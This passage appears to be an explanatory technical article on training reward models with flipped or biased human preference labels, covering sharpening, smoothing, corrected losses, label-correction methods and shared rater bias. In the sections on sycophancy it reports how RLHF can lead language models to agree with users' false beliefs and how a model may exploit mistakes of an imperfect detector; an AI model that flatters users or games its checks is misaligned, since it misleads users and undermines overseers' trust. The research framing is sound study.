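This classifier needs many more labels when some are flipped. In the bound on its error, the number of labels n is multiplied by (1 − 2ε)², which is 0.36 at 20% flips and 0.04 at 40%, so 10,000 labels with a 40% flip rate are worth about 400 clean ones. Unlike the random flips, the classifier's remaining errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, and examples far from the boundary mostly get correct labels.

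The theorem says that retraining improves accuracy if ε is close enough to 50% and n lies, up to unknown constants, between

k/(1 − 2ε)² · ln(k/(1 − 2ε)²) and k²/(1 − 2ε)²

where k is again the number of dimensions. For 1,000 dimensions and 40% flips, that is from about 250,000 to 25 million labels. With fewer labels the first model is presumably too poor to teach the second, and with more it has little left to correct. The benefit grows with the flip rate and with the gap between the classes. In an illustration with well-separated classes, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. With the same number of examples and the same amount of label noise but a narrower gap, it achieved nothing.

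A variant called consensus-based retraining keeps only the examples whose predicted label matches the given label. In the pooling example, the label predicted from five other pairs is wrong 5.8% of the time, and the pair's own label is wrong 20% of the time. If these errors are independent, the two labels agree on about 77% of pairs, and only 1.5% of those pairs are mislabeled. A real model has also trained on the pair's own label, so its errors are not independent of that label's errors and the filter works less well.

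Das and colleagues tested the variant on labels they had deliberately corrupted using a technique that protects people's privacy by randomising what they report. The variant raised accuracy by 6.4 points for an image classifier and by 11.7 points for a small language model that sorts news stories. It also did better than keeping only the examples on which the model was most confident. This comparison is relevant to sharpening, which also relies on the model's confidence.

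### Updating the labels during training

Iterative Data Smoothing, the method of Zhu and colleagues, is the closest of these to a procedure for real reward models. After each pass over the data, it updates every label:

new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · σ(d)

The prediction σ(d) is unsharpened, and β is between 0 and 1. Each update starts from the previous label, so the direct weight of the rater's original choice shrinks every time. At β = 0.7, the value used for the language-model experiments, that weight is 2.7% after three updates.

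The method targets pairs that raters have rarely compared. Suppose three answers have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. The third answer has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, minimizing the ordinary loss pushes its score infinitely far above the first answer's, and a language model trained on these scores would choose the wrong answer.

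Smoothing prevents this because scores and labels move at different speeds. With a thousand comparisons, the margin reaches the raters' vote share before the labels have changed much. A single comparison hardly moves the margin, so the prediction stays near 50%, the label drifts towards it, and the vote loses its influence.

Zhu and colleagues prove that predictions come close to the vote share if training lasts long enough for the scores to settle but not long enough for the labels to drift. Run forever, their equations have a single resting point, with every pair at 50%. That last result appears to come from a simplification. Their equations move the label of a minority vote towards 1 − σ(d), whereas the algorithm as printed moves every label on the pair towards σ(d). If we follow the printed algorithm with small steps, a pair that shares no parameters with others comes to rest where

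σ(d) = m − (β/s) · d

with m the vote share and s the speed at which the margin moves. A 73% vote with s a hundred times β ends at 72%. A single vote with β ten times s ends at 51%. So the algorithm seems to keep well-supported preferences for as long as it runs.

Sharpening would remove this protection. With σ(d/T) in the update, the only resting points are 0%, 50% and 100%, and 50% is unstable. The lone wrong vote would leave the prediction slightly on the wrong side of 50%, and the updates would slowly move it to certainty in the wrong label.

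In simulations with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, the test loss of an ordinary fit began to rise during training while the loss with smoothing kept falling, though each plot shows a single random run. For the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, used it to relabel Anthropic's comparisons, and trained models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on the result. The ordinary models overfitted after one or two passes, while the smoothed ones kept improving until they converged. When the researchers trained language models against these reward models, the true reward eventually fell with the ordinary one and kept rising with the smoothed one. The simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry model and so made more errors on close pairs, which means the experiment doesn't isolate uniform random flips. The researchers also went back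 to the best checkpoint after each pass, because a bad set of updated labels could do harm.

### No single temperature undoes the flips

Random flips pull preferences towards 50% and sharpening pushes them away from it, so one might hope to choose a T that exactly cancels the flips. Let p* be the probability that a rater prefers the first answer before any flip. The observed probability is

p = (1 − 2ε)p* + ε

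For ε = 0.2, the 1/T needed to restore the original preference is the margin that produces p* divided by the margin that produces p.

| Before flips, p* | Observed, p | 1/T needed | Result at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 1.7 | 62% |
| 80% | 68% | 1.8 | 82% |
| 90% | 74% | 2.1 | 89% |
| 99% | 79.4% | 3.4 | 94% |
| 100% | 80% | infinite | 94% |

No single temperature is right for every row, but T = 0.5 comes within about two points of the true preference for preferences up to 90%. It is this accurate only because the flip rate is 20%. Any sharpening overshoots when the labels are clean, and with 40% flips, restoring 90% from the observed 58% requires 1/T = 6.8 rather than 2.

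The flip rate can't be inferred from the data for a single pair either. An observed preference of 60% could be a true 60% with no flips, a true 67% with 20% flips, or unanimity with 40% flips. If the flip rate ε is known, no temperature is needed, because the true preference can be calculated exactly from the observed preference p as p* = (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, express this inverse in terms of margins. With a = ε/(1 − ε), the corrected margin is

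d* = ln[(e^d − a) / (1 − a · e^d)]

At ε = 0.2, the formula turns the margin for 74% into the margin for 90% and the margin for 56% into the margin for 60%. It breaks down for predictions above 80%, which uniform flips at this rate could not have produced. To train a reward model on the corrected scale from the start, they use the loss

loss = −ln[(e^d + a) / (e^d + 1)]

where d is now the margin of the answer that the rater chose. Up to a constant, this is the negative logarithm of (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), the probability of the recorded label once flips are taken into account. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time amounts to the same correction with ε = 5%.

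The corrected loss gives less weight to labels that the model considers very unlikely. If the model gives the chosen answer only a 5% probability of being the better one, the gradient with respect to the margin has size 0.95 under the ordinary loss and 0.12 under the corrected loss at ε = 0.2. Unlike a sharpened target with λ = 1, the corrected loss never pushes the model away from the label.

Robust DPO, a 2024 method, corrects for a known flip rate ε. It takes (1 − ε) times the loss for the recorded label, subtracts ε times the loss for the opposite label, and divides by 1 − 2ε. Averaged over random flips, the result equals the ordinary loss on the clean labels. At ε = 0.2 the weights are 4/3 and −1/3, which is equivalent to label smoothing with a negative α and a target probability of 133% for the chosen answer. No prediction can reach that target, so training on an isolated pair with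 one label increases the margin without limit.

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared these losses by having each reward model pick the best of 20 answers and asking GPT-5 whether the pick beat the language model's default answer. On a summarisation dataset with 40% of labels flipped, a 3-billion-parameter reward model won 69.1% of comparisons when trained with the ordinary loss, 68.6% with the reward-model version of robust DPO's correction, and 77.5% with the new loss. On Anthropic's helpfulness data at the same flip rate, the win rates were much closer, at 69.7%, 72.4% and 72.6% respectively.

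The flip rate is unknown in practice, so they tune a. They prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm if one answer in every pair is preferred with certainty before any flips. That condition does not hold for the pasta pair with the mistake repaired, where six raters in ten prefer the short answer as a matter of taste. Correcting for 40% flips turns that 60% into 100%.

### What one label can reveal

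Correcting individual labels, rather than the average effect of flips, requires distinguishing flipped labels from clean ones. A common approach is to distrust the labels with the highest loss. *ROPO* includes a theorem on how accurate the model has to be for this to work. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped and, in each of two pairs, raters prefer the better answer 60% of the time. A perfectly fitted model assigns each better answer a probability of 54%. If one pair has a clean label favoring the better answer and the other has a flipped label favoring the worse one, the model assigns those labels probabilities of 54% and 46%. The clean label is guaranteed to have the lower loss only if each prediction is within 4 percentage points of the perfect fit. If raters preferred the better answers 90% of the time, the tolerance would be 16 points.

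*ROPO* therefore changes the loss before filtering. It reduces the influence of labels that strongly disagree with the model's predictions, discards the pairs with the highest losses, and then repeats the process. When 40% of the labels were artificially flipped, its win rate fell by at most 4%.

Even a perfect model runs into a limit. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, suppose that the true margin d of a pair is known and that its one label is equally likely to be sound or flipped. The best possible guess about which it is has an error rate of

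1 / (1 + e^|d|)

When raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, 40% of honest votes go to the less popular answer. That share falls to 10% for a 90–10 split and 1% for 99–1. These honest votes look exactly like flipped votes for the more popular answer. If 20% of votes are flipped, then by Bayes' rule a vote for the less popular answer is more likely flipped than honest only if more than 80% of raters would have chosen the other answer.

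Every flip among n labels can be identified if all margins exceed ln n by a fixed proportion. For 20,000 pairs, ln n is about 9.9, which corresponds to a 99.995% preference for one answer. If a fixed share of the pairs have margins below some constant, the chance of identifying all the flips goes to zero as the dataset grows. A model may still learn from many similar pairs which answer raters prefer, even if it can't tell which labels were flipped.

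Luo and colleagues propose giving each label a weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the label counts as usual, at 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0 the model trains on the opposite label. Their algorithm fits a model with DPO, lowers the weights of labels that clearly conflict with the model's predictions, then refits and repeats. Labels that match the predictions keep a weight of exactly 1, whereas sharpening changes the target for nearly every pair. For a linear model whose margins grow faster than ln n, they prove that the method finds the right direction for the model's parameters and identifies nearly all the flips, even if a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof requires the first fit to point in approximately the right direction already, and flips that depend on the answers' features can prevent this. The theorem also doesn't show that repeated passes help, and it doesn't cover the settings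 used for the language-model experiments.

Their simulations report two kinds of error, which a single accuracy figure would not distinguish. With random flips at rates from 10% to 40%, the average relative error in the weights was 0.632 for ordinary DPO, 0.406 for robust DPO and 0.381 for the new method. The angle between the estimated and true weights, which determines the rankings, hardly changed, at 0.383, 0.383 and 0.378, compared with 0.150 for a model trained on the correct labels. Nearly all the improvement was in the size of the weights, which rescaling could also have restored.

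The results were better when flips affected only clear-cut pairs, those with true margins of at least 3.5. The method then flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the clean labels, and the angle fell from 0.150 to 0.092, close to the 0.078 achieved with correct labels. When flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the angle fell only from 0.591 to 0.566.

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 19,852 comparisons and measured how often its answers beat those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. With 30% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO won 34.5% of the time, robust DPO 40.0% and the new method 55.1%. Yet the new method flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the clean ones. PLC-DPO, a rival method that mixes every label with its reverse, won 54.0% of the time, although its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often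 than chance. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no flips were added, winning 52.8% and 53.8% of the time. Much of the gain therefore probably came from something other than finding the flips, perhaps from gentler training on every pair that was hard to fit.

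## Why shared rater bias survives sharpening

If labels are flipped at random at a moderate rate, the data still contain the correct ranking, and a reward model can learn it. But a bias that raters share can make the labels favor the worse answer, and those labels can't be distinguished from honest labels given by people with different standards.

### Two groups of raters, one set of labels

Suppose raters judge each answer by its true quality, Q, plus a bonus of b points for each unit of length, L. They prefer the first answer with probability

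σ( (Q₁ − Q₂) + b(L₁ − L₂) )

Now imagine a second group with no bias at all, for whom length really is part of what makes an answer good. For them, the quality of an answer is Q + bL, and they prefer the first answer with probability

σ( (Q₁ + bL₁) − (Q₂ + bL₂) )

The two expressions are equal for every pair. The groups therefore produce labels with the same distribution, however many pairs they judge.

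A training procedure that receives only pairs and labels must produce the same reward model for both groups, apart from chance differences such as the order of the data. If the bonus is large enough to reverse some pairs, that model can't be right about both groups. This applies to sharpening at any temperature and mixing weight, and to filtering, averaging several models or repeating the process. The model's predictions are computed from the pairs and labels, so they add no information about which group did the rating.

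Dumoulin and colleagues found that a reward model learns what its raters tend to prefer, and they illustrated this with a simulation. They chose a preference distribution with two peaks, and a small network recovered both from 32,768 comparisons. A network that learns everything raters like will also learn their preference for longer responses.

When labels are flipped at random, the flip rate is also uncertain. But the two answers rank in the same order at any flip rate below half, so a reward model can rank them correctly without an estimate of that rate.

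Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation can't, in general, separate what a person wants from their biases. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. They argue that the simplest combinations include absurd ones, such as a person who wants exactly whatever they do. A person with the opposite wants and an equally opposite planner is about as simple as the sensible description. The argument assumes that simplicity is measured in a reasonable programming language, and nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely. In the length example, the simplest explanation is wrong if the raters are biased,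 because "length is part of quality" is a shorter description than "quality, plus a separate bias towards length". Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that someone has to supply assumptions about what counts as a bias, and that observation alone can't provide them.

### Growing confident in the worse answer

If a short answer is better than a long one by a true margin of 0.5, but the raters' preference for longer answers reduces that margin by 1.0, the reward model fits a margin of −0.5.

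| Stage | Margin of the short answer | Probability that it is preferred |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | +0.5 | 62% |
| First fit to the biased labels | −0.5 | 38% |
| Sharpened once at T = 0.5 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Sharpened twice | −2.0 | 12% |

If 20% random flips had been the only problem, sharpening once would have brought the prediction close to the true 62%. With the bias, the first fit already ranks the pair wrongly, and sharpening makes the model confident in the wrong ranking. The error also becomes harder to catch, because a trainer who sends uncertain pairs to better judges might well send a pair at 38%, but probably not one at 12%.

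Hiring more raters doesn't help if they share the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers a case where stressful working conditions shift what raters reward, perhaps towards answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If this affects 20% of the labels and moves each affected label's probability by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. If raters also work in groups of 200 under the same conditions, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. This correlation makes the bias harder to measure, but the average shift is still three points. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test and does not claim that it has happened in any particular model.

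### Preserving a bias and amplifying it

Refitting a linear model on soft sharpened targets only rescales it, so the +0.5 for quality and −1.0 for length in the example above become +1.0 and −2.0. The ratio between them stays the same, and in this sense sharpening preserves the bias without amplifying it.

Whether the stretch matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. It makes no difference when the developer simply keeps the highest-scoring of several answers, but it does in reinforcement learning. There the penalty for drifting from the original model is usually β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and the best possible result gives each answer y the probability

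π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original model and r is the reward. Dividing every score by T gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/(βT))

which is the result of training on the unsharpened scores with a penalty of βT. Two rounds of sharpening at T = 0.5 therefore have the same effect as cutting the penalty to a quarter.

Suppose the original language model is equally likely to give the short answer and the long one, and β is 0.5. After training on the true quality scores, it would give the short answer 73% of the time. With the biased scores, that share falls to 27%, then to 12% after one round of sharpening and 2% after two. Doubling β after each round would keep it at 27%.

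Small biases can grow a lot this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's shift from 50% to 53% adds only 0.12 to the margin, but at β = 0.1 that multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 3.3. Sharpening the scores once at T = 0.5 raises the factor to 11.

Stretching the scores can reverse the direction in which training changes behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study why language models agree with users' false beliefs. They find that ideal training increases agreement exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is larger over the original model's agreeing answers than over its correcting answers. As β shrinks, these averages depend increasingly on the highest scores, so a few unusual answers can determine whether agreement increases.

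Suppose half of the original model's answers agree with the false belief and half correct it. Every correcting answer scores 0.5. Of the agreeing answers, 95% score 0 and the most charming 5% score 2.5. At β = 1, the average of exp(score/β) is 1.56 for agreeing answers and 1.65 for correcting ones, so training lowers the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 49%. If sharpening has doubled the scores, these averages become 8.37 and 2.72, and training raises the share to 75% instead. This happens even though doubling the scores changes no rankings and correcting answers still have the higher average score.

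Some forms of self-training do change the ratio of bias to quality. Suppose the accurate answer is the longer one in half of a dataset's pairs and the shorter one in the other half. Raters give 0.5 points for accuracy and 1.0 for length, as before, so the longer answer wins by 1.5 points if it is accurate and by 0.5 if it isn't. Raters choose it 82% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second. The gap between those percentages is the only evidence in the data that raters value accuracy.

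With soft sharpened targets, the longer answer still gets a higher target probability when it is accurate than when it isn't. But if the trainer overwrites every label with the model's preferred answer, the longer answer wins every pair and this difference disappears. A linear model that starts from zero weights, or has any penalty on large weights, then learns zero weight on accuracy. Dropping the human labels that contradict the model has nearly the same effect, because all the remaining labels favour the longer answer. A small weight on accuracy can remain, since more labels are kept for pairs in which the longer answer is accurate.

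The same procedure would have helped if raters had cared more about accuracy than length. With 1.0 points for accuracy and 0.5 for length, every overwritten label favors the accurate answer, and the refitted model gives no points for length. Overwriting removes the feature with the smaller weight.

Taori and Hashimoto (*Data Feedback Loops*, 2022) make a similar distinction for models whose outputs end up in later training data. They imagine photographs of female healthcare workers in which nothing shows whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, and two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A classifier that always gives the more likely label will label everyone a nurse, while one that draws labels at random in proportion to its predictions will keep the share at two thirds. Sharpening at T = 0.5 before drawing the labels lies between the two, raising the share of nurses to 80% in the first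 round and 94% in the second.

They also prove a limit on how far such a loop can drift. If each newly trained model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, and each round adds m human labels and k labels from the model, the total drift never exceeds δ(m + k)/m. That is 5δ if one new label in five comes from a person. But they measure drift from the human labels, so a bias that the raters share doesn't count as drift, and new labels from the same raters keep reintroducing it.

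### When only some raters are biased

Suppose 30% of raters are biased towards length. The unbiased raters choose the short answer 62% of the time and the biased ones 38%, so raters choose it 55% of the time overall. Sharpening once at T = 0.5 mostly corrects for the biased minority by raising the prediction to 60%, close to the true 62%, although a second round overshoots to 69%.

A minority of biased raters can still prevail if their bias is strong enough. If the bias lowers the short answer's score by 2.0 points instead of 1.0, these raters choose it only 18% of the time, and they need to make up only 28% of raters to bring its overall share of the vote below 50%. Sharpening then pushes the model's predictions further towards the longer answer.

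The same process weakens a minority preference even when it is legitimate. With the mistake in the pasta pair fixed, 60% of raters prefer the short answer and 40% the long one, purely by taste. Two rounds of sharpening at T = 0.5 raise the model's predicted probability that a rater prefers the short answer from 60% to 84%.

Training the language model makes this worse. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that if 51% of people prefer one answer to another, maximising reward without a penalty makes the language model give only the majority's answer. The usual KL penalty doesn't solve the problem, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the pasta pair, if both answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, a 60% preference for the short answer makes the language model give it 98% of the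 time. Sharpening the reward model once raises this to 99.97%.

Xiao and colleagues propose a different regulariser, which rewards varied answers and makes the language model's probabilities match the reward model's preferences. This method would reproduce a sharpened preference too, so it can protect the 40% only if the reward model still gives them 40%.

Sharpening can strengthen the minority view on a pair, because the reward model has to fit many pairs at once. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 55% of the vote, and everyone prefers B to C. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a Bradley–Terry model that can give each answer any score ranks answers by their average share of the vote against the others, a voting rule known as the Borda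 count. B averages 72.5% and A averages 55%, so the model ranks B first.

Solving the equations for this example gives a predicted probability of 63% that a rater prefers B to A, although 55% of raters chose A. Sharpening at T = 0.5 raises that to 74%. If the developer had first replaced the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which Halpern and colleagues report is common practice, A would have come first, even though 45% of raters rank it last. Sharpening the votes and sharpening the model's predictions can therefore favour different raters.

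In practice, it is hard to tell which minority is mistaken. According to *NUTMEG* (2025), a method for separating errors from real disagreement, existing models of rater competence treat the consensus as correct and so risk discarding valid labels from minority groups. Excluding raters who look unreliable can also change the majority's judgement. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters, and the majority's judgement of harm changed on 18.6% of prompts.

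### What if the model knows more than its raters?

A serious objection to the argument about the two groups of raters is that it assumes training uses only pairs and labels. Real reward models start out as language models trained on large amounts of text, which gives them a source of information outside the labels. Such a model may represent the fact that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains even if no rater checked it. The labels might then only need to identify a concept the model already has, such as accuracy, and training on its own predictions could bring its judgments in line with that concept.

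*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, self-training reduces a classifier's weight on a spurious feature to zero. The classifier first learns from labelled data in which the spurious feature tends to accompany the correct label. It then trains on its own predictions for unlabelled data in which the feature is independent of the correct label.

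The conditions are demanding. The useful features must form well-separated groups, with a gradual range between confident and uncertain examples. The first classifier must already be fairly accurate on the unlabelled data and must not rely too heavily on the spurious feature. Chen and colleagues also keep the overall size of the weights fixed, so the model can't become more confident by scaling them up and has to move weight from one feature to another.

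A simpler case than theirs shows why the starting point matters. Let a be the weight on accuracy and l the weight on length, and suppose that each feature favours one answer or the other by one unit, independently. Chen and colleagues use the loss exp(−|d|), which is small when the model is confident. If l is larger than a, the average loss is

e^(−l) · (e^a + e^(−a)) / 2

This falls when l grows and when a shrinks. With the total size of the weights fixed, training moves weight from accuracy to length until none is left on accuracy. If a is larger than l, training moves weight from length to accuracy instead. In the running example, the raters give 0.5 for accuracy and 1.0 for length, so this kind of self-training would reduce the weight on accuracy to zero.

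If the weights were 1.0 for accuracy and 0.5 for length, self-training would improve the reward model. An inaccurate answer that was three units longer than an accurate one would score 0.5 higher under the first model, but lower once self-training had removed the weight on length.

For a pretrained model to correct its raters in this way, their labels must reward accuracy more than length overall, even if they are wrong about many individual pairs. The model must represent accuracy clearly, and its training data must include enough pairs in which length and accuracy vary independently. Training must also be able to shift weight between features instead of only widening the margins between scores. Finally, the model must not have learned the same bias in pretraining, though it may have, since people with similar tastes wrote much of the text. The ordinary raters' labels can't confirm that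 accuracy is the right feature to keep, so someone has to assume that or check it separately.

The knowledge of the language model being trained can also limit the damage. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the change in the share of answers that agree with a false belief is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the original model's share of such answers. This factor is 0.25 if the original model agrees half the time and about 0.01 if it agrees 1% of the time. If the language model rarely makes the mistake, a biased reward model has few chances to reward it, although a strong enough reward can still make a rare answer common.

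### Information that separates bias from quality

If a dataset records who supplied each label, researchers can compare raters with different biases. Suppose one group's labels give the short answer a margin of −0.5 and another group's give it +0.2. Both groups rated the same answers, so the difference of 0.7 must come from the raters. But the true margin could be +0.5, with biases of −1.0 and −0.3, or +0.2, with biases of −0.7 and zero. To determine it, researchers still need an assumption, such as that one group is unbiased or that the biases average out to zero.

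A little more data from each rater can reveal a lot about the groups, but not which group is right. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per rater, unlike one, can identify the mix of rater types under mild conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also recommends asking for richer feedback than a choice between two answers when the groups are unknown. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether a split vote reflects lasting differences between raters, judgements that a forced choice conceals, or both.

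Developers can also vary who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts will favour answers that agree with the prompt more than independent raters do, because they share the beliefs in it. Developers could test this by collecting labels from both groups for the same pairs of answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would use rater identities and timestamps to look for changes in the same person's judgements over a session, which stable differences between people can't explain.

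Suppose careful judges without the bias label 100 pairs like the one in the running example. About 62 of their labels should favour the short answer, which gives an estimated margin of +0.5 with a standard error of about 0.2. The reward model's margin is −0.5, so its estimated bias is −1.0, with a 95% interval from roughly −1.4 to −0.6. If the bias is the same across the whole dataset, those 100 labels are enough to correct the ranking of every similar pair.

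A trainer can also use trusted labels to detect that sharpening is doing harm. Measured against the careful judges' preferences, the average loss on this pair rises from 0.79 after the first fit to 1.37 after two rounds of sharpening. The loss on held-out labels from the ordinary raters would also rise, because the short answer wins 38% of their votes and the sharpened model predicts only 12%. But a trainer who relied on those labels would move the prediction back to 38% and conclude that the model was fine.

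**Known bias features.** If researchers know that a feature should not count, they can measure it and deduct its effect from the score. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest such correction for sycophancy. On prompts that contain a false belief, they deduct

β · ln(m_agree / m_correct)

from the score of each agreeing answer, where the two m's are the averages of exp(r/β) from before. They make no deduction if the result is negative. In the earlier example with the charming answers, no deduction is needed before sharpening, but 1.12 points are needed afterwards.

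This correction stops training from increasing agreement above the original language model's level, but it doesn't guarantee that this level was right. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often imply their beliefs rather than state them, and that a language model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Length is easy to measure, but it is harder to choose how much to deduct for it, because some questions need long answers.

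A developer can check some properties of an answer without relying on raters' judgement, for example by running tests on code, putting a proof through a proof checker or looking up the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres. Because the results don't come from the raters' labels, they can reveal an error that every rater shares. These checks can't settle matters of taste, such as whether an answer about the boiling point should include cooking tips.

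## Experiments with randomly flipped labels

In most experiments on random flips, researchers swap the winner and the loser in a known share of the training pairs. They train one model on this data in the ordinary way and another with a correction method, then test both on pairs they left alone. Because they know which pairs they swapped, they can also check whether the method found them.

This design can show whether a method recovers from random flips, but it gives no evidence about shared rater bias. Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowers this to 56%. A method that undoes every flip restores the original 60%, and doing so raises its score on the test labels because they have the same bias.

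Errors already in the dataset also distort the results. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 20–30% of the labels in Anthropic's comparisons are unreliable. If 25% are wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random corrects some wrong labels but raises the true error rate to 35%. A perfect model would agree with only 75% of the untouched test labels, and a method that corrected an original mistake would be scored as wrong.

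Some studies report accuracy on the test pairs. Others have a judge, usually another AI model, compare the corrected language model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. If the DPO model was trained on the same flipped labels, it gets worse as the flip rate rises, so the corrected model's win rate can rise without that model improving.

### Reversing suspicious labels

One method from 2024 reverses suspicious labels before the final training run. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, start from about 50 trusted labels and proceed as follows:

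1. Train a language model on the trusted pairs with DPO.
2. For every pair in the noisy dataset, measure how improbable the model finds each answer (its perplexity), and subtract the logarithm of the rejected answer's perplexity from that of the chosen answer. A high difference suggests a flipped label.
3. Fit two bell curves to these differences, one for clean labels and one for flipped ones.
4. Add the pairs at both extremes to the training set, reversing the labels at the suspicious end, and train again. Repeat with a larger share of the data.
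5. Reverse every label beyond the point where the two curves cross, and train the final model on the result.

Swapping a pair changes only the sign of its difference, so random flips produce two curves that mirror each other. If the curves have means of −μ and +μ and a standard deviation of s, and a share ε of the labels is flipped, they cross at

(s² / 2μ) · ln((1 − ε)/ε)

The threshold for reversing a label is zero when half the labels are flipped and rises as flips become rarer. The method therefore requires stronger evidence to reverse a label in a cleaner dataset.

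Step 4 is self-training on hard labels, the T → 0 limit of sharpening. Unlike the method described earlier, it starts from trusted labels and uses a separate language model to make the corrections.

With 40% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO on Llama-2-7B reached a reward accuracy of 53.2%, and DPO on the corrected labels reached 94.9%. Kong and colleagues also trained separate reward models, which the flips affected much less. At the same flip rate, their accuracy was 86.3% with ordinary training and 93.2% with correction. At a 10% flip rate, correction lowered the reward model's accuracy slightly, from 96.6% to 96.4%.

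Their main dataset, Golden HH, is unusually easy. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) describes it as Anthropic's prompts with the preferred answers replaced by higher-quality ones. A model can probably recognise many of the preferred answers by their style, which would explain why 50 examples are enough. On a harder dataset of OpenAssistant conversations with 40% of labels flipped, correction raised a smaller model's accuracy from 52.4% to 68.5%.

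Accuracy depends heavily on the number of trusted labels. On Golden HH with 40% of labels flipped, it was 81.4% with 10 trusted labels, 88.3% with 20, 95.4% with 50 and 96.0% with 200. Robust DPO, a much simpler method that only adjusts the loss for the flip rate, scored 90.5%, higher than correction with 10 or 20 trusted labels.

### Correcting labels during training

Cho and colleagues use no trusted labels. Their method, posterior label correction, runs inside DPO and treats each label as a mixture of clean, flipped and tied. It starts from the margin d of the labelled winner over the labelled loser, subtracts the running average of such margins, and divides by their running standard deviation. With z for the result, the three states receive weights in proportion to

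clean: e^(z/0.55)
flipped: e^(−z/0.55)
tied: e^(−|z|/1.15)

The main experiments use these numbers. The full formula also multiplies each weight by a constant. The paper doesn't give the constants' values, so the examples below assume they are equal.

The clean share of a pair trains the model on the human label, and the flipped share trains it on the reverse. The tied share uses the loss ln(1 + e^|d|), which is the ordinary loss for whichever label the model gives the lower probability. This loss therefore pushes the margin towards zero, the opposite of sharpening.

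The method then mixes this corrected loss with the ordinary one. The mixing weight λ is zero during warm-up, by default the first 7% of training. After that it grows with the lead of the strongest state, up to 0.85. For a pair with z = −1, the shares are 2% clean, 91% flipped and 6% tied, and λ eventually reaches about 0.76. If the model scores the labelled loser higher, the target for the labelled winner falls from 100% to about 30%.

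These targets are close to sharpened ones. Without the tied state, the clean share would be σ(2z/0.55), a logistic function of a stretched margin. If we ignore the subtraction of the average, this is sharpening with a T of about 0.28 times the standard deviation of the margins. T is below 1 if that standard deviation is below 3.6, which is likely given the small scale Cho and colleagues use for their margins.

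Subtracting the average margin, though, can push the target below 50% even when the model favours the labelled winner. Suppose the average margin and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and one pair has a margin of 0.1. The model gives the labelled winner a 52% chance, so sharpening alone would keep the target above 50% at any temperature. With the average subtracted, z is −0.8 and the target drops to about 34%. The method can therefore reverse a flipped label that the model has already partly learned, but it can also reverse a correct label on a close pair.

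Cho and colleagues tested the method by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback after randomly flipping some of the labels. They compared its answers with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. The model trained with the method won 66.9% of comparisons at a 5% flip rate, 65.6% at 10%, 71.3% at 20% and 61.9% at 30%. The next-best method, *ROPO*, which filters out high-loss pairs, won 55.6%, 55.0%, 65.0% and 56.9% at the same flip rates. The test used only 80 prompts, giving a standard error of about five points, so the peak at 20% is probably due to chance.

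A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the method was compared with DPO trained on the same flipped labels. On the Nectar dataset, its win rate was 50.0% with no added flips, 56.5% with 20% of labels flipped and 72.3% with 30% flipped. On ORPO-mix, the win rates at the same flip levels were 50.9%, 60.5% and 69.5%. On UltraFeedback, however, the method's win rate averaged 60.7% across three models even with no added flips.

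The judge in these tests was another reward model. It gave the 7-billion-parameter model a win rate of 76.9% on the 80 prompts, but the rate fell to 61.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. The win rate also depends on the random seed. DPO models trained with three different seeds had an average win rate of only 41.3% against a fixed DPO model on those prompts.

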